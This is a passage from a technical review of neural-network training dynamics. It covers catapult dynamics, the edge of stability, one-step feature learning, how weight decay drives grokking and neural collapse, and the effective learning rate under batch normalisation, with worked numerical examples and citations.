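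They also found the best accuracy at learning rates above 2/K whenever they trained at every rate for the same number of steps. This comparison favours large rates, which make more progress in the same number of steps. When they held η times the number of steps constant instead, the Wide ResNet still did best above 2/K, but a plain convolutional network was equally accurate at every rate up to the maximum. So a catapult does not always improve accuracy, even when it lowers the curvature.

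### Sharpness and the edge of stability

A catapult needs a learning rate that is too large for the network at initialisation, but a network that starts out stable can also reach the threshold later, if its sharpness rises. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. On a quadratic loss with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc, so the steps diverge when c exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. A curvature of 150 gives a factor of −0.5, and the steps converge, while a curvature of 250 gives −1.5, and they overshoot further each time. For squared loss and small errors, the sharpness is close to the top eigenvalue K, so this is the same threshold as in the catapult model.

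*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) tracked sharpness during gradient descent on the full training set. Sharpness tended to rise for as long as the learning rate allowed, which the paper calls progressive sharpening. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A learning rate of 0.1 would be stable at the start of that run but unstable once sharpness passed 20. Keeping the whole run stable would take a learning rate under 0.0009, which would make training too slow to be practical.

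With a larger rate, training doesn't break down when the sharpness reaches 2/η. Cohen and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01. When the sharpness reached 2/η = 200, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and a little over 200 steps later the loss spiked. The loss then fell again, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered around 200, a regime called the edge of stability. In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, and the sharpness immediately began to climb towards 300, because the higher learning rate had been limiting it.

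Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the swings do not grow forever. Suppose the weights are displaced by x along the sharpest direction q, and write h for the sharpness and g for the gradient without the displacement. The gradient is then approximately

g + x h q + (x²/2) ∇h

The middle term mostly cancels out because x changes sign at every step, but the last term adds up because x² is always positive. It pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and the push is stronger when the swings are bigger. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings die down and progressive sharpening resumes. The catapult equations have the same structure, since the fall in K is proportional to f².

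A linearised network with squared loss lacks this protection. Its loss is exactly quadratic, so its sharpness is the same everywhere (∇h is zero), and training diverges if the sharpness is above the threshold. A network that trains successfully at the edge of stability is therefore not following its linearisation. Progressive sharpening is also evidence against lazy training, because with a fixed kernel, the curvature of a squared loss barely changes. Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wider networks, in shallower networks and on easier tasks.

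At the edge of stability, a larger learning rate makes the kernel grow less, because the ceiling 2/η is lower. Cohen and colleagues mention an earlier observation by Kopitkov and Indelman that the top eigenvalue of the tangent kernel itself levelled off at 2/η. The ceiling limits the kernel's size in one direction, and only experiments can show whether the kernel also lines up better with the labels.

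The catapult model does not reproduce the hovering. Its kernel finished at 0.15 when the threshold was 1.33, because nothing in the model raises K after it falls. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that other well-understood models, including two-layer networks, often finish with a similar gap, whereas deep networks finish just under 2/η. They built a simple function that behaves like the deep networks and proved why it finishes near the threshold.

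Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, showed that progressive sharpening also depends on the learning rate, η. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps in batches of 4,096, with learning rates from about 10⁻⁷ upwards. At the lowest rates the final sharpness was below its initial value, at middle rates it was above, and at high rates it fell in proportion to 1/η. The low-rate result is partly due to too little training. When Lee and Lee plotted sharpness against η times the number of steps, the low-rate curves nearly coincided, and the loss in those runs had barely fallen. The runs had probably covered only the start of the training trajectory, where Cohen and colleagues also saw a brief dip in sharpness.

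Cohen and colleagues report that under small-batch SGD the sharpness does not settle at any particular value, although larger learning rates and smaller batches both keep it lower. Momentum, which adds a share of the previous update to each new one, also changes the threshold. For the standard form with a share of 0.9, the threshold is 3.8/η.

### Why one learning rate can be both large and small

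A learning rate is only large or small relative to a network's kernel, and the kernel depends on γ. In the shared-weight chain of Atanasov and colleagues, the kernel is

K = L² w^(2L−2) / γ²

When γ is small, w barely moves from 1 and K stays near L²/γ², so the largest stable learning rate, 2/K, is proportional to γ². When γ is large, K also starts at L²/γ², but w has to grow to about γ^(1/L) to reach the target. This raises K to about L²γ^(−2/L), so the largest stable learning rate becomes proportional to γ^(2/L).

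The γ^(2/L) law therefore comes from progressive sharpening. For two layers and γ = 100, K grows from 0.0004 to 0.0404. Measuring the kernel only at initialisation would give a learning-rate limit of η = 5,000, but the actual limit is about 50.

Now take a chain of four layers and train it with η = 0.04:

| γ | Largest stable η | η = 0.04 relative to this limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000012 | 3,200 times too large |
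| 1 | 0.044 | 90% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 3% |

At γ = 100, the weight takes about 300 steps to approach its target with η = 0.04 and about a dozen with η = 1.2. An experimenter who stopped after 100 steps with η = 0.04 would see almost no learning in the network with the strongest tendency to learn features.

The learning rate η also has a lower limit, which depends on the number of steps T. In the lazy chain, training multiplies the error by e^(−L²ηT/γ²), so η must be at least of order γ²/T to reduce the error noticeably. In the very rich chain, the activations can only change noticeably if w moves by about 1, which takes a learning rate of order γ/T. The usable range at large γ therefore runs from γ/T to γ^(2/L). With more than two layers, this range narrows as γ increases and closes at about γ = T^(L/(L−2)). Ignoring constants, it closes at γ = 1,000,000 for four layers and 1,000 steps, and at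 a smaller γ for deeper networks trained for the same number of steps.

Atanasov and colleagues compared this map with sweeps over γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, using fully connected, convolutional and residual networks as well as vision transformers. The boundaries looked similar across architectures and changed only with the loss function. The best learning rate followed the same two laws as the stability limit. The exponent 2/L is best supported in plain feed-forward networks, where they confirmed that the final sharpness scales as γ^(−2/L). Depth is harder to define in networks with skip connections.

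The catapult model can be described in the same terms by setting γ = 1/√n, so its wide networks are networks with small γ. The output has to reach about 1/γ before the kernel changes substantially, so smaller γ should produce larger loss spikes. Atanasov and colleagues observed this and found no catapults at large γ. They also note that width does not affect catapults when γ is fixed independently of width.

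### What one large step can learn

Sharpness and kernel size give little information about which features a network learns. Theorists have made more progress on this by studying only the first step or two of training. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues began this line of work in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022), which studies a network with one hidden layer of N neurons. Its inputs are vectors of d independent Gaussian numbers, and N, d and the number of examples n all grow in proportion. They took one gradient step on the hidden layer, then fitted the last layer to fresh examples by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

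In that step, the weights of neuron i change by approximately

η μ aᵢ · (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ xⱼ

where aᵢ is the neuron's outgoing weight and μ is the average slope of the activation function. The sum is the same for every neuron, so they all move along a single direction. That direction is an average of the inputs weighted by their targets, and it estimates the linear part of the target function. Since aᵢ is about 1/√N, a neuron whose weight vector starts with length 1 moves a distance of about η/√N. With 10,000 neurons, η = 1 moves it by about 1% of its length, and η = 100 moves it by about its whole length.

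If η stays constant as N grows, the trained features give lower test error than the initial random ones, but not lower than the best linear function of the input. If η grows as √N, the trained features provably beat that linear function for some targets. A broad class of fixed kernels, including the network's initial tangent kernel, cannot beat it in this setting. If the nonlinear part of the target makes up 30% of its variance, the test error of these kernels is at least 30% of that variance, whatever the ridge penalty.

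The result depends on the target having a linear part. If y depends on the input only through z² − 1, where z is the input's component along some direction, then the average of yⱼxⱼ is close to zero and the network learns almost nothing from the first step. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) extended the analysis to a second step. If the step sizes are proportional to N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents below ½, the number of directions that stand out in the weights after the second step is α₂/(½ − α₁), rounded down. Exponents of 0.4 and 0.45 give four directions, while 0.1 and 0.3 give none.

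Moniri and Hassani also found that reusing the first batch for the second step lets the network learn directions in which the target has no linear part, provided the step sizes are right. With a fresh batch, it can still learn only directions in which the target has a linear part. Offline training may therefore find features that online training misses over the same two steps. The 2026 analysis *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* finds that first-layer updates mix the kernel's eigenfunctions and favour functions aligned with the target, by an amount that depends on how the step size scales.

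### When learned features lower test error

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, worked out when one step helps and when it does harm. Their networks can have any number of layers but no nonlinear activations. Let K₀ be the matrix of inner products between the training inputs, divided by the input dimension D, and let y be the vector of targets. In very wide networks, the feature kernel of layer ℓ after one step is

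K₀ + (η² d_ℓ / n²) K₀ y yᵀ K₀, with d_ℓ = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ²

The step adds a single pattern, which depends on the targets, to the kernel. Doubling the learning rate makes this pattern four times as strong. It is also stronger in deeper layers, because d_ℓ grows from 1 in the first layer to 385 in the tenth. When D is large, the change matters only if η²d_ℓ is comparable to D. A CIFAR-10 image has D = 3,072 values, so the learning rate would have to be about 55 for the first layer and 3 for the tenth, in this model's units.

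Ridge regression with the new kernel gives exactly the old predictions multiplied by a constant of at least 1. The ridge penalty shrinks predictions towards zero, which suppresses noise but also weakens the signal. The gradient step scales both back up, so it lowers test error only if the stronger signal reduces error more than the added noise increases it.

To find out when it is, Bhandarkar and Hanin used inputs with variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + β. The targets are a linear function of the input plus noise of variance σ². The number ρ measures how well the special direction lines up with the one that determines the targets, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. With ψ = n/D examples per input dimension, and ψ below 1, they proved that one step of feature learning can beat the best possible ridge regression on the original kernel if

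(1 + βψ)² / [β(1 + β)(1 − ψ)²] < ρ²/σ² < (1 + βψ)³ / [β(1 + β)(1 − ψ)³]

The ratio ρ²/σ² acts as a signal-to-noise ratio. For ψ = 0.5, the bounds are:

| Extra variance β | Lower bound on ρ²/σ² | Upper bound on ρ²/σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 84 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 105 |

When the special direction is weak, the bounds are met only if the labels are almost free of noise. As the direction gets stronger, the lower bound falls towards ψ²/(1 − ψ)², which is 1 here. When the ridge penalty is close to zero, the lower bound is the exact point above which feature learning improves on ridge regression alone. For larger penalties, the two bounds are only a sufficient condition, so feature learning may also help outside them. The upper bound ensures that some ridge penalty is useful, which matters because the step has no effect on predictions without one.

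If β or ρ is zero and the labels contain noise, there is no threshold. The gradient step still adds its pattern to the kernel, and a larger learning rate still strengthens that pattern, but the resulting predictor always does worse than well-tuned ridge regression on the original kernel. Predicting test error in this model therefore requires knowing something about the data as well as how much the features changed. The threshold may not carry over to ordinary networks. Ba and colleagues found an advantage from one large step even though their inputs had no special direction, because their network was nonlinear.

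### Finite data, cross-entropy and normalisation

Real image classifiers differ from these models in at least three ways that could change the conclusions, most obviously in their training data. The catapult model and the shared-weight chain each train on one example, so the map of γ against η doesn't include the size of the training set. A network trained on 1,000 images and one trained on a million can sit at the same point, even though the first is far more likely to overfit. The one-step theorems do include the number of examples, but Ba and colleagues fit the last layer to fresh data because reusing the old examples would make the features and the data statistically dependent and the analysis considerably more complicated. In ordinary offline training, every layer learns from the same images.

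Most of the theory also uses squared loss, while classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class. When the output is far from the target, the gradient of squared loss keeps growing with the error, but the gradient of cross-entropy levels off, so the network can take much larger steps without diverging. In lazy networks trained with cross-entropy, Atanasov and colleagues found catapults for learning rates between about γ² and γ, a range that spans a factor of about 100 at γ = 0.01. With squared loss, they found catapults only in a narrow band around γ². Their small model used a soft label that gives the correct class a probability of 73%, which keeps the solution finite. With ordinary labels of 0 and 1, the loss can keep falling as the output grows without limit.

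Cross-entropy also makes sharpness a less reliable proxy for change in the kernel. Late in training, Cohen and colleagues saw the sharpness fall while the top eigenvalue of the tangent kernel kept rising. Confident predictions make the loss flatter as a function of the output, which lowers the sharpness regardless of how the features change.

Batch normalisation reverses the effect of weight size on training stability. In the catapult model, doubling all the weights makes the kernel four times as large, so the network can become stable by shrinking its weights. Doubling the weights that feed a batch-normalised layer leaves the network's output unchanged but halves the output's gradient with respect to those weights. Their contribution to the kernel falls to a quarter, so training becomes more stable as these weights grow.

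## Theory: how weight decay pulls a network out of lazy training

A catapult changes the kernel within a few dozen steps, but only at learning rates above 2/K, whereas weight decay changes it slowly at any learning rate. To show how weight decay does this, we can return to the two-weight network and its lazy run from u = 10 and v = 0.

With η = 0.01, the output uv reaches its target of 1 in a single step. Now add weight decay of λ = 0.005. Both weights shrink a little, the output slips slightly below 1, and the loss gradient pushes it back up. The gradient for each weight is the error times the other weight, so nearly all of this push goes to v. Over many steps v grows and u shrinks, while the output stays within 1% of the target:

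| Step | u | v | Kernel u² + v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 100.0 |
| 20,000 | 3.69 | 0.27 | 13.7 |
| 40,000 | 1.51 | 0.66 | 2.7 |
| 60,000 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 2.0 |

Each step multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by about e^(−2ηλ), so the two weights end up nearly equal. Rich training from two small starting weights would have reached the same point directly. Because u loses about 90% of its value, a linearisation at the starting point cannot describe the run.

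*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) plots this drift for the same model. It also proves that in wide feature-learning networks, weight decay shifts the solution by an amount that does not vanish as λ goes to zero. In the two-weight network, halving λ doubles the time the drift takes but hardly changes where it ends.

Here the drift does not affect any prediction, because the output depends only on the product uv. In a larger network, two sets of weights can agree on every training image and disagree on new ones, so the drift can raise or lower test accuracy. Whittle and colleagues argue that the drift is especially harmful to pretrained networks, whose initial features are already useful.

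### The error that weight decay leaves behind

The push on v came from a small error that remained after fitting. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this error for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^D. The degree D is 2 for the two-weight network and equals the number of weight layers for a ReLU network without biases.

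Let the loss be half the sum of squared errors plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², and let time t be the learning rate times the number of steps. For tiny steps:

1. dθ/dt = ∇f · (y − f) − λθ
2. df/dt = K(y − f) − λ ∇f · θ
3. df/dt = K(y − f) − Dλf

Lines 1 and 2 are the earlier kernel equations with decay added. Line 3 uses Euler's identity for homogeneous functions, ∇f · θ = Df. While the kernel stays fixed, the network fits each eigenvector of K separately. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ, the output stops changing when Λ(y − f) = Dλf. The share of the target that remains unfitted is then

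Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

For a network with D = 2:

| Eigenvalue Λ | Unfitted share, λ = 0.001 | Unfitted share, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 67% |

This is ridge regression with a penalty of Dλ. The largest errors remain in the directions with small eigenvalues, which the current features represent poorly. Training accuracy can still be 100%, since it depends only on which class has the highest score, and the right class usually has the highest score even when that score is 0.8 rather than 1.

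The λ in the formula can differ from the weight decay set in the optimiser. Most software averages the squared errors instead of summing them, which weakens the data term relative to the penalty. In Pracher and colleagues' main experiment, λ is 4,232 times the optimiser's setting.

### How the leftover error reshapes the kernel

The kernel can't stay fixed forever under weight decay. In a network with D = 2, the kernel is quadratic in the weights, so if the weights shrink at rate λ, the kernel shrinks at rate 2λ. *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization* (Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, 2020) derives how the kernel of an infinitely wide homogeneous network changes over time under weight decay, and analyses the rise in training loss that can follow. The loss can rise because, by the formula above, the unfitted share grows as Λ falls. If Λ falls from 1 to 0.1 at λ = 0.01, that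 share grows from 2% to 17%.

Shrinking all the weights uniformly would leave the scale-free measure S at zero, so it does not count as feature learning. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved that weight decay can do more. With large initial weights and very weak decay, the networks they studied first reach the kernel solution, then later change sharply to a solution that separates the classes by a wide margin for the size of its weights. This gave a rigorous version of the idea that grokking is a move from lazy to rich training.

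Pracher and colleagues add an equation for what drives the kernel in between. In a network with one hidden layer, they follow a single direction that matters for the task, with kernel strength Λ and target component y:

dΛ/dt = a(y − f) − 2λΛ

The number a measures how much the kernel grows along this direction when a gradient step corrects the output along it. Once the network has fitted what it can, the leftover error is 2λy/(Λ + 2λ), and the equation becomes

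dΛ/dt = 2λ [ ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ ]

Weight decay thus causes both the growth and the shrinkage. In a direction with no target component, y is zero and Λ shrinks to zero. In a direction with a target component, Λ settles at −λ + √(λ² + ay), which is close to √(ay) when decay is weak. The two-weight network satisfies the first equation exactly, with a equal to four times the output. Its kernel should therefore settle near √4 = 2, as it does in the table. The kernel fell because it started far above this level. A task direction that starts below its own level will grow.

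Since λ multiplies the whole right-hand side, the changes take a time of about 1/λ, or 1/(ηλ) steps. With λ = 0.0005, that is 20,000 steps for η = 0.1 and 200,000 steps for η = 0.01. The learning rate therefore affects features in a second way. If two networks train for the same number of steps with the same λ, the one with the larger η gets further through the slow phase, even if neither comes near the stability threshold.

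The result for the leftover error holds for any dataset, as long as the kernel stays fixed. The kernel equation requires stronger assumptions. It treats one direction in isolation and assumes that a is positive and roughly constant, which homogeneity does not guarantee.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) derives a similar mechanism in a different way. In a network with one hidden layer, the output layer first fits the labels using random hidden features. The gradient that then reaches the hidden layer carries information about the labels and is proportional to the weight decay λ when λ is small. Tian trained networks with 2,048 hidden neurons on 40% of all pairs in addition modulo 71. The networks grokked with weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

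This process can also start without weight decay. Tian cites earlier reports of grokking without decay, from small initial weights or a large initial learning rate, and attributes this to useful gradients reaching the hidden layer before the output layer has finished fitting.

The features that emerge need not generalise either. When trained on 20% of the pairs in addition modulo 127, Tian's networks learned general features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but memorising features at 0.005.

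### A grid of 7,560 networks

The kernel equation predicts that weight decay can be too weak or too strong. Suppose the network generalises once Λ reaches some level Λ_g. With weak decay, Λ eventually reaches Λ_g, but perhaps not within the available training steps. Stronger decay makes Λ change faster but also lowers the level at which it settles. If λ exceeds (ay − Λ_g²)/(2Λ_g), Λ never reaches Λ_g. Just below this value, Λ grows more slowly and the delay increases logarithmically. Far enough above it, the unfitted share becomes so large that the network misclassifies its training examples.

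To test this, Pracher and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 23, where the network receives two numbers and has to give the remainder of their sum after division by 23. They used 84 learning rates from 0.1 to 100 and 90 decay strengths from 0.000005 to 0.002. Each network had 256 hidden neurons and no biases, and trained for 24,000 steps on 368 of the 529 possible pairs. Four of the runs show the possible outcomes:

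| η | λ | 1/(ηλ) in steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.000033 | 34,900 | Fits the training pairs but does not generalise |
| 2.36 | 0.00012 | 3,600 | Reaches 90% held-out accuracy at step 8,300 |
| 1.43 | 0.0012 | 560 | Training accuracy peaks at 95%, then falls to 20% |
| 28.7 | 0.00019 | 180 | Never fits the training pairs |

At weak decay, the border between memorising and generalising was close to ηλ = 0.00011, so networks generalised if the 24,000 training steps were at least about 2.6 times 1/(ηλ). Among the networks that generalised, the number of steps needed to first reach 10% held-out accuracy was also proportional to 1/(ηλ). The critical decay was about 0.0007 for generalisation and 0.00084 for fitting.

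The same scaling appeared in 1,890 small transformers, although their biases and layer normalisation (which is similar to batch normalisation but rescales each example separately) violate the homogeneity assumption. Half of the transformers that generalised had reached 80% held-out accuracy by time 0.92/(ηλ).

These results support the predicted timing much better than the predicted kernel growth. Pracher and colleagues did not measure Λ in the grid. They inferred its starting value and the threshold Λ_g from the shape of the border, and the two inferred values differ by only 0.03%. If these values were taken literally, the kernel would hardly have to change. The fit also needs an extra factor of 25 to get the time right. Pracher and colleagues therefore treat the inferred values as effective quantities that do not determine how much the kernel grew. The critical value of 0.0007 comes from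 the same fit and coincides with the upper end of the range of λ used in it.

### The same delay with fixed features

A linear model can produce the same delay without any feature learning. Suppose the model outputs θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and the correct rule is y = x₁. The only training example is (1, 0) with target 1, and the weights start at θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 10. Gradient descent soon brings θ₁ close to 1. The training example gives no gradient for θ₂, so the model predicts about 11 instead of 1 for the new input (1, 1). Only weight decay can remove this error. With learning rate η = 0.1 and weight decay λ = 0.0005, θ₂ falls to 3.7 after 20,000 steps and to 0.5 after 60,000. The model therefore generalises long after it fits the training example, on the time scale 1/(ηλ), although its features x₁ and x₂ never change.

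*To Grok Grokking* (2026) gives the first complete proof of grokking in ridge regression. Training there first approaches the solution it would reach without decay, then moves to the one with the smallest weights among those that fit the training data. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) solves the late phase of a linear model with momentum and finds a rate of about ηλ/(1 − β) per step, where β is the share of the previous update that carries over. With the common choice β = 0.9, the 20,000 steps above become 2,000. In this model, one part of the weights affects predictions on new data and another does not, but both decay at the same rate. The weights can therefore keep changing by large amounts for just as long without improving those predictions.

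*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) gives a more general account of delayed generalisation, one that does not depend on a switch between regimes. It covers a broad family of networks with squared loss and weight decay, and splits the test error into parts due to the data, to imperfect fitting, and to how much the learned function varies between training examples. Generalisation comes late if the fitting error vanishes before the variation decays.

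Timing alone therefore can't show that weight decay caused feature learning, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge. Two of their smaller experiments are more informative. In one, they trained a network on addition modulo 97 and measured its kernel, after removing changes in the kernel's overall size. Between steps 3,000 and 20,000, wave-like patterns that suit modular addition became stronger, although training accuracy was already high for much of this time. The kernel of a model with fixed features can't change in this way. However, the experiment used only one network, and the patterns could in principle have accompanied the improvement without causing it.

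In the other experiment, Pracher and colleagues deliberately changed the kernel. They trained 40 pairs of networks, giving both networks in each pair the same initial weights and data. For the first 3,000 of 30,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel towards that of a trained teacher network. These networks reached 50% held-out accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for their partners. So a better kernel early in training makes a network generalise sooner, even when the penalty is removed long before it generalises. The experiment does not show how much of the kernel's improvement in ordinary training comes from weight decay, since the penalty also passed on some of what the teacher had learned about addition.

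In grokking, accuracy can jump suddenly even if the kernel changes gradually. The network classifies a held-out example correctly as soon as the correct class scores higher than every other class. If this happens for many examples at similar values of Λ, accuracy jumps while Λ grows smoothly. This fits the earlier finding of Chou and colleagues that features improve well before test accuracy does.

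### Fitting, shrinking and alignment

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, look at individual neurons, where a change in features is directly visible. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a single number x as input. Each neuron has an outgoing weight a, and an incoming weight and bias that together form an arrow of length r and angle φ. The angle determines which inputs activate the neuron and is, in effect, its feature. With weight decay, the three quantities change as follows:

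- da/dt = −2rq − λa
- dr/dt = −2aq − λr
- dφ/dt = −2(a/r) q′

Here q(φ) is the average, over the training examples, of the prediction error times the output of a neuron with angle φ and length 1, and q′ is the slope of q. Weight decay appears in the first two equations but not in the third, so it shrinks neurons but cannot turn them. Only the prediction error can turn a neuron, and without decay the error would vanish once the network had fitted the data.

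In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained 200 neurons on four points for 80,000 steps, with large initial weights, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, so 1/(ηλ) was 10,000 steps. Training went through three stages.

The **fitting** stage took about 450 steps. The neurons' angles stayed widely scattered, and the training error settled at the value that ridge regression with the current kernel would give. Xu and colleagues prove that in very wide networks, the kernel changes by a vanishing fraction during this stage, so training is lazy.

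**Shrinking** lasted until about step 16,000. At first the leftover error is too small to offset the decay, so the kernel shrinks roughly as e^(−2λt) and the error grows as e^(2λt). If this continued for 10,000 steps, the error would grow about sevenfold. The force that turns the neurons grows with the error, and the shrinking stops when the error is large enough to offset the decay. For a neuron with positive a = r, the equations above show that this balance occurs at q = −λ/2.

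**Alignment** took up the rest of the run. The neurons' sizes barely changed, but their angles converged on a few common values, which Xu and colleagues call condensation. Neurons with the same angle compute the same feature up to scale, so the 200 neurons ended up computing only a few distinct features. The balance point also sets how fast the angles converge. Near a minimum of q with depth λ/2, differences between angles shrink roughly as e^(−λt), or by a factor of e every 10,000 steps. The test error fell late in training, as in grokking.

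The shrinking stage is consistent with Pracher and colleagues' theory, even though in that theory the leftover error makes the kernel grow. In both cases, decay shrinks the kernel in every direction, while the error strengthens only the directions the task requires. The starting point determines which effect is larger at first. A network can therefore learn features while its kernel gets smaller overall, which is another reason to prefer kernel measures that ignore scale.

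Xu and colleagues also repeated the run without decay. The network fitted just as quickly from the same large initial weights, but its neurons never aligned. When it started from small weights, the neurons aligned even without decay, but fitting took longer. So on this task, weight decay let a network with large initial weights fit quickly and still align its neurons.

The proofs for the last stage assume that neurons are exactly balanced and that each keeps responding to the same training examples. Xu and colleagues based these assumptions partly on what they observed in their experiments. The theorems also don't guarantee that the neurons align with the right features. When the target had three bends, the trained networks ended up with more groups of neurons than the target required.

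### Neural collapse under weight decay

In networks with several outputs, weight decay can also cause neural collapse. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof that covers the training of a whole deep network. Most earlier proofs treated the last-layer features as free variables, which leaves out the images and the layers that process them.

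The proof requires a network that ends in at least two linear layers, and it combines two facts about the trained network. First, the network fits the labels closely, so the last layer gives all images of a class almost the same output. Their features can then differ only in directions that the last layer maps to zero. Second, the linear layers are balanced, which means that consecutive weight matrices W₁ and W₂ satisfy W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, the matrix version of u² = v². A balanced W₁ produces no features in directions that W₂ maps to zero, so the features of each class shrink to a point (NC1).

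Weight decay balances the linear layers, just as it balanced u and v. The loss first falls to a low level in a time that grows only as log(1/λ), while the weights stay within a fixed distance of their initial values. The imbalance between the linear layers then decays exponentially over a time of order 1/λ, or 1/(ηλ) steps.

The assumptions are strict:

- The first layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, and from the second layer on, no layer is wider than the one before. For CIFAR-10, the first layer would need 50,000 neurons.
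- The activation function is smooth, and its slope stays between some positive number and 1. This rules out ReLU, although a smoothed version of leaky ReLU qualifies.
- The second layer starts with small weights and the others with large ones.
- Training uses squared loss and the full training set at every step, with small enough η and λ.

Jacot and colleagues prove that the class means are arranged symmetrically (NC2) and align with the last layer's weights (NC3) under two further conditions. There must be many linear layers, and their combined effect must not stretch some directions far more than others. Balanced layers share the stretching equally. If the linear layers together stretch one direction 100 times as much as another, each layer does so by a factor of 10 when there are two layers, but only about 2.2 when there are six.

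A large learning rate can help here because it bounds the kernel at the edge of stability. Jacot and colleagues show that a bounded kernel limits how unevenly at least some of the linear layers can stretch their inputs. Their evidence for the edge of stability comes from earlier experiments.

Experiments tested the predictions on a fully connected network trained on MNIST and on a ResNet-20 with extra layers trained on CIFAR-10. In both, the class means became more symmetric as the number of linear layers increased, while NC1 depended little on the number of layers. The ResNet-20 was trained for 5,000 epochs with η = λ = 0.001, so 1/(ηλ) was a million steps. Ordinary training with these settings would stop long before the layers had balanced.

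The theorem does not require the labels to be related to the images, so a network that met its assumptions would collapse even if the training labels were shuffled. This may help explain why the ResNet-18 that Nam and colleagues trained on shuffled labels scored almost as rich as one trained on real labels. Collapse shows that the features have adapted to the training labels, whether or not those labels can be predicted for new images.

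None of these derivations covers standard image classifiers, and batch normalisation removes the starting point of the argument. The scale of the weights before a normalised layer does not affect the network's output, so D = 0 for those weights. The unfitted share, Dλ/(Λ + Dλ), is then zero, so decay on those weights leaves no error to reshape the kernel and has to act through the effective learning rate instead.

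## Theory: how batch normalisation ties learning rate and weight decay together

To see how weight decay acts through the effective learning rate, let w be the incoming weights of a single unit in a batch-normalised layer. For any positive number c, the loss satisfies

L(cw) = L(w)

This property is called scale invariance, and differentiating it gives two facts about the gradient:

1. Differentiating by c and setting c = 1 gives w · ∇L(w) = 0. The gradient is at right angles to the weights.
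2. Differentiating by w gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w). Doubling the weights halves the gradient.

*Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (Li, Lyu and Arora, 2020) uses the toy loss x²/(x² + y²), where x and y are weights. The loss depends only on the ratio of x to y, so doubling both weights leaves it unchanged but halves its gradient, from (0.5, −0.5) at (1, 1) to (0.25, −0.25) at (2, 2).

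Now write w = ru, where r is the length of the weights and u their direction. By the second fact, the gradient at w is g/r, where g is the gradient at u. One SGD step without decay gives

ru − ηg/r = r (u − (η/r²) g)

The direction therefore moves as if the weights had length 1 and the learning rate were η/r², where r = ‖w‖. This is called the effective learning rate. If the weights grow from length 1 to length 10, the effective learning rate falls to a hundredth of its original value.

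The formula comes from *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017), which concluded that weight decay does not regularise a normalised network and only changes its learning rate. The derivation treats the batch mean and standard deviation as constants when computing the gradient, which *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) points out is wrong. The effective learning rate is the same either way, but the gradient is at right angles to the weights only if the calculation includes how the batch statistics change with the weights.

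Scale invariance also changes the effect of the initial weights' scale. Without normalisation, larger initial weights make a network lazier. With normalisation, multiplying all the weights before normalised layers by s leaves the output unchanged and divides their effective learning rate by s². If s > 1, the network then follows the same path more slowly, given tiny steps, no decay and the remaining weights held fixed. Dividing the output by γ still changes how lazy the network is, because no normalisation follows the last layer.

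### The balance between growth and shrinkage

A step at right angles to the weights always makes them longer, while decay makes them shorter. By Pythagoras, the squared length after one step is

(1 − ηλ)² ‖w‖² + η² ‖∇L‖²

Without weight decay, the weights can only grow. In a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100, this growth cut the first layer's effective learning rate tenfold in 50 epochs, according to *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018). With weight decay, the effective learning rate stayed roughly constant between scheduled changes to the learning rate.

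The length stops changing when growth and shrinkage cancel. Dropping a negligible term in η²λ², this happens when 2ηλ‖w‖² = η²‖∇L‖², or

η‖∇L‖ / ‖w‖ = √(2ηλ)

The left side is the length of the step divided by the length of the weights, which for small steps is the angle the weights turn through. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this angle is 0.01 radians per step, a little over half a degree.

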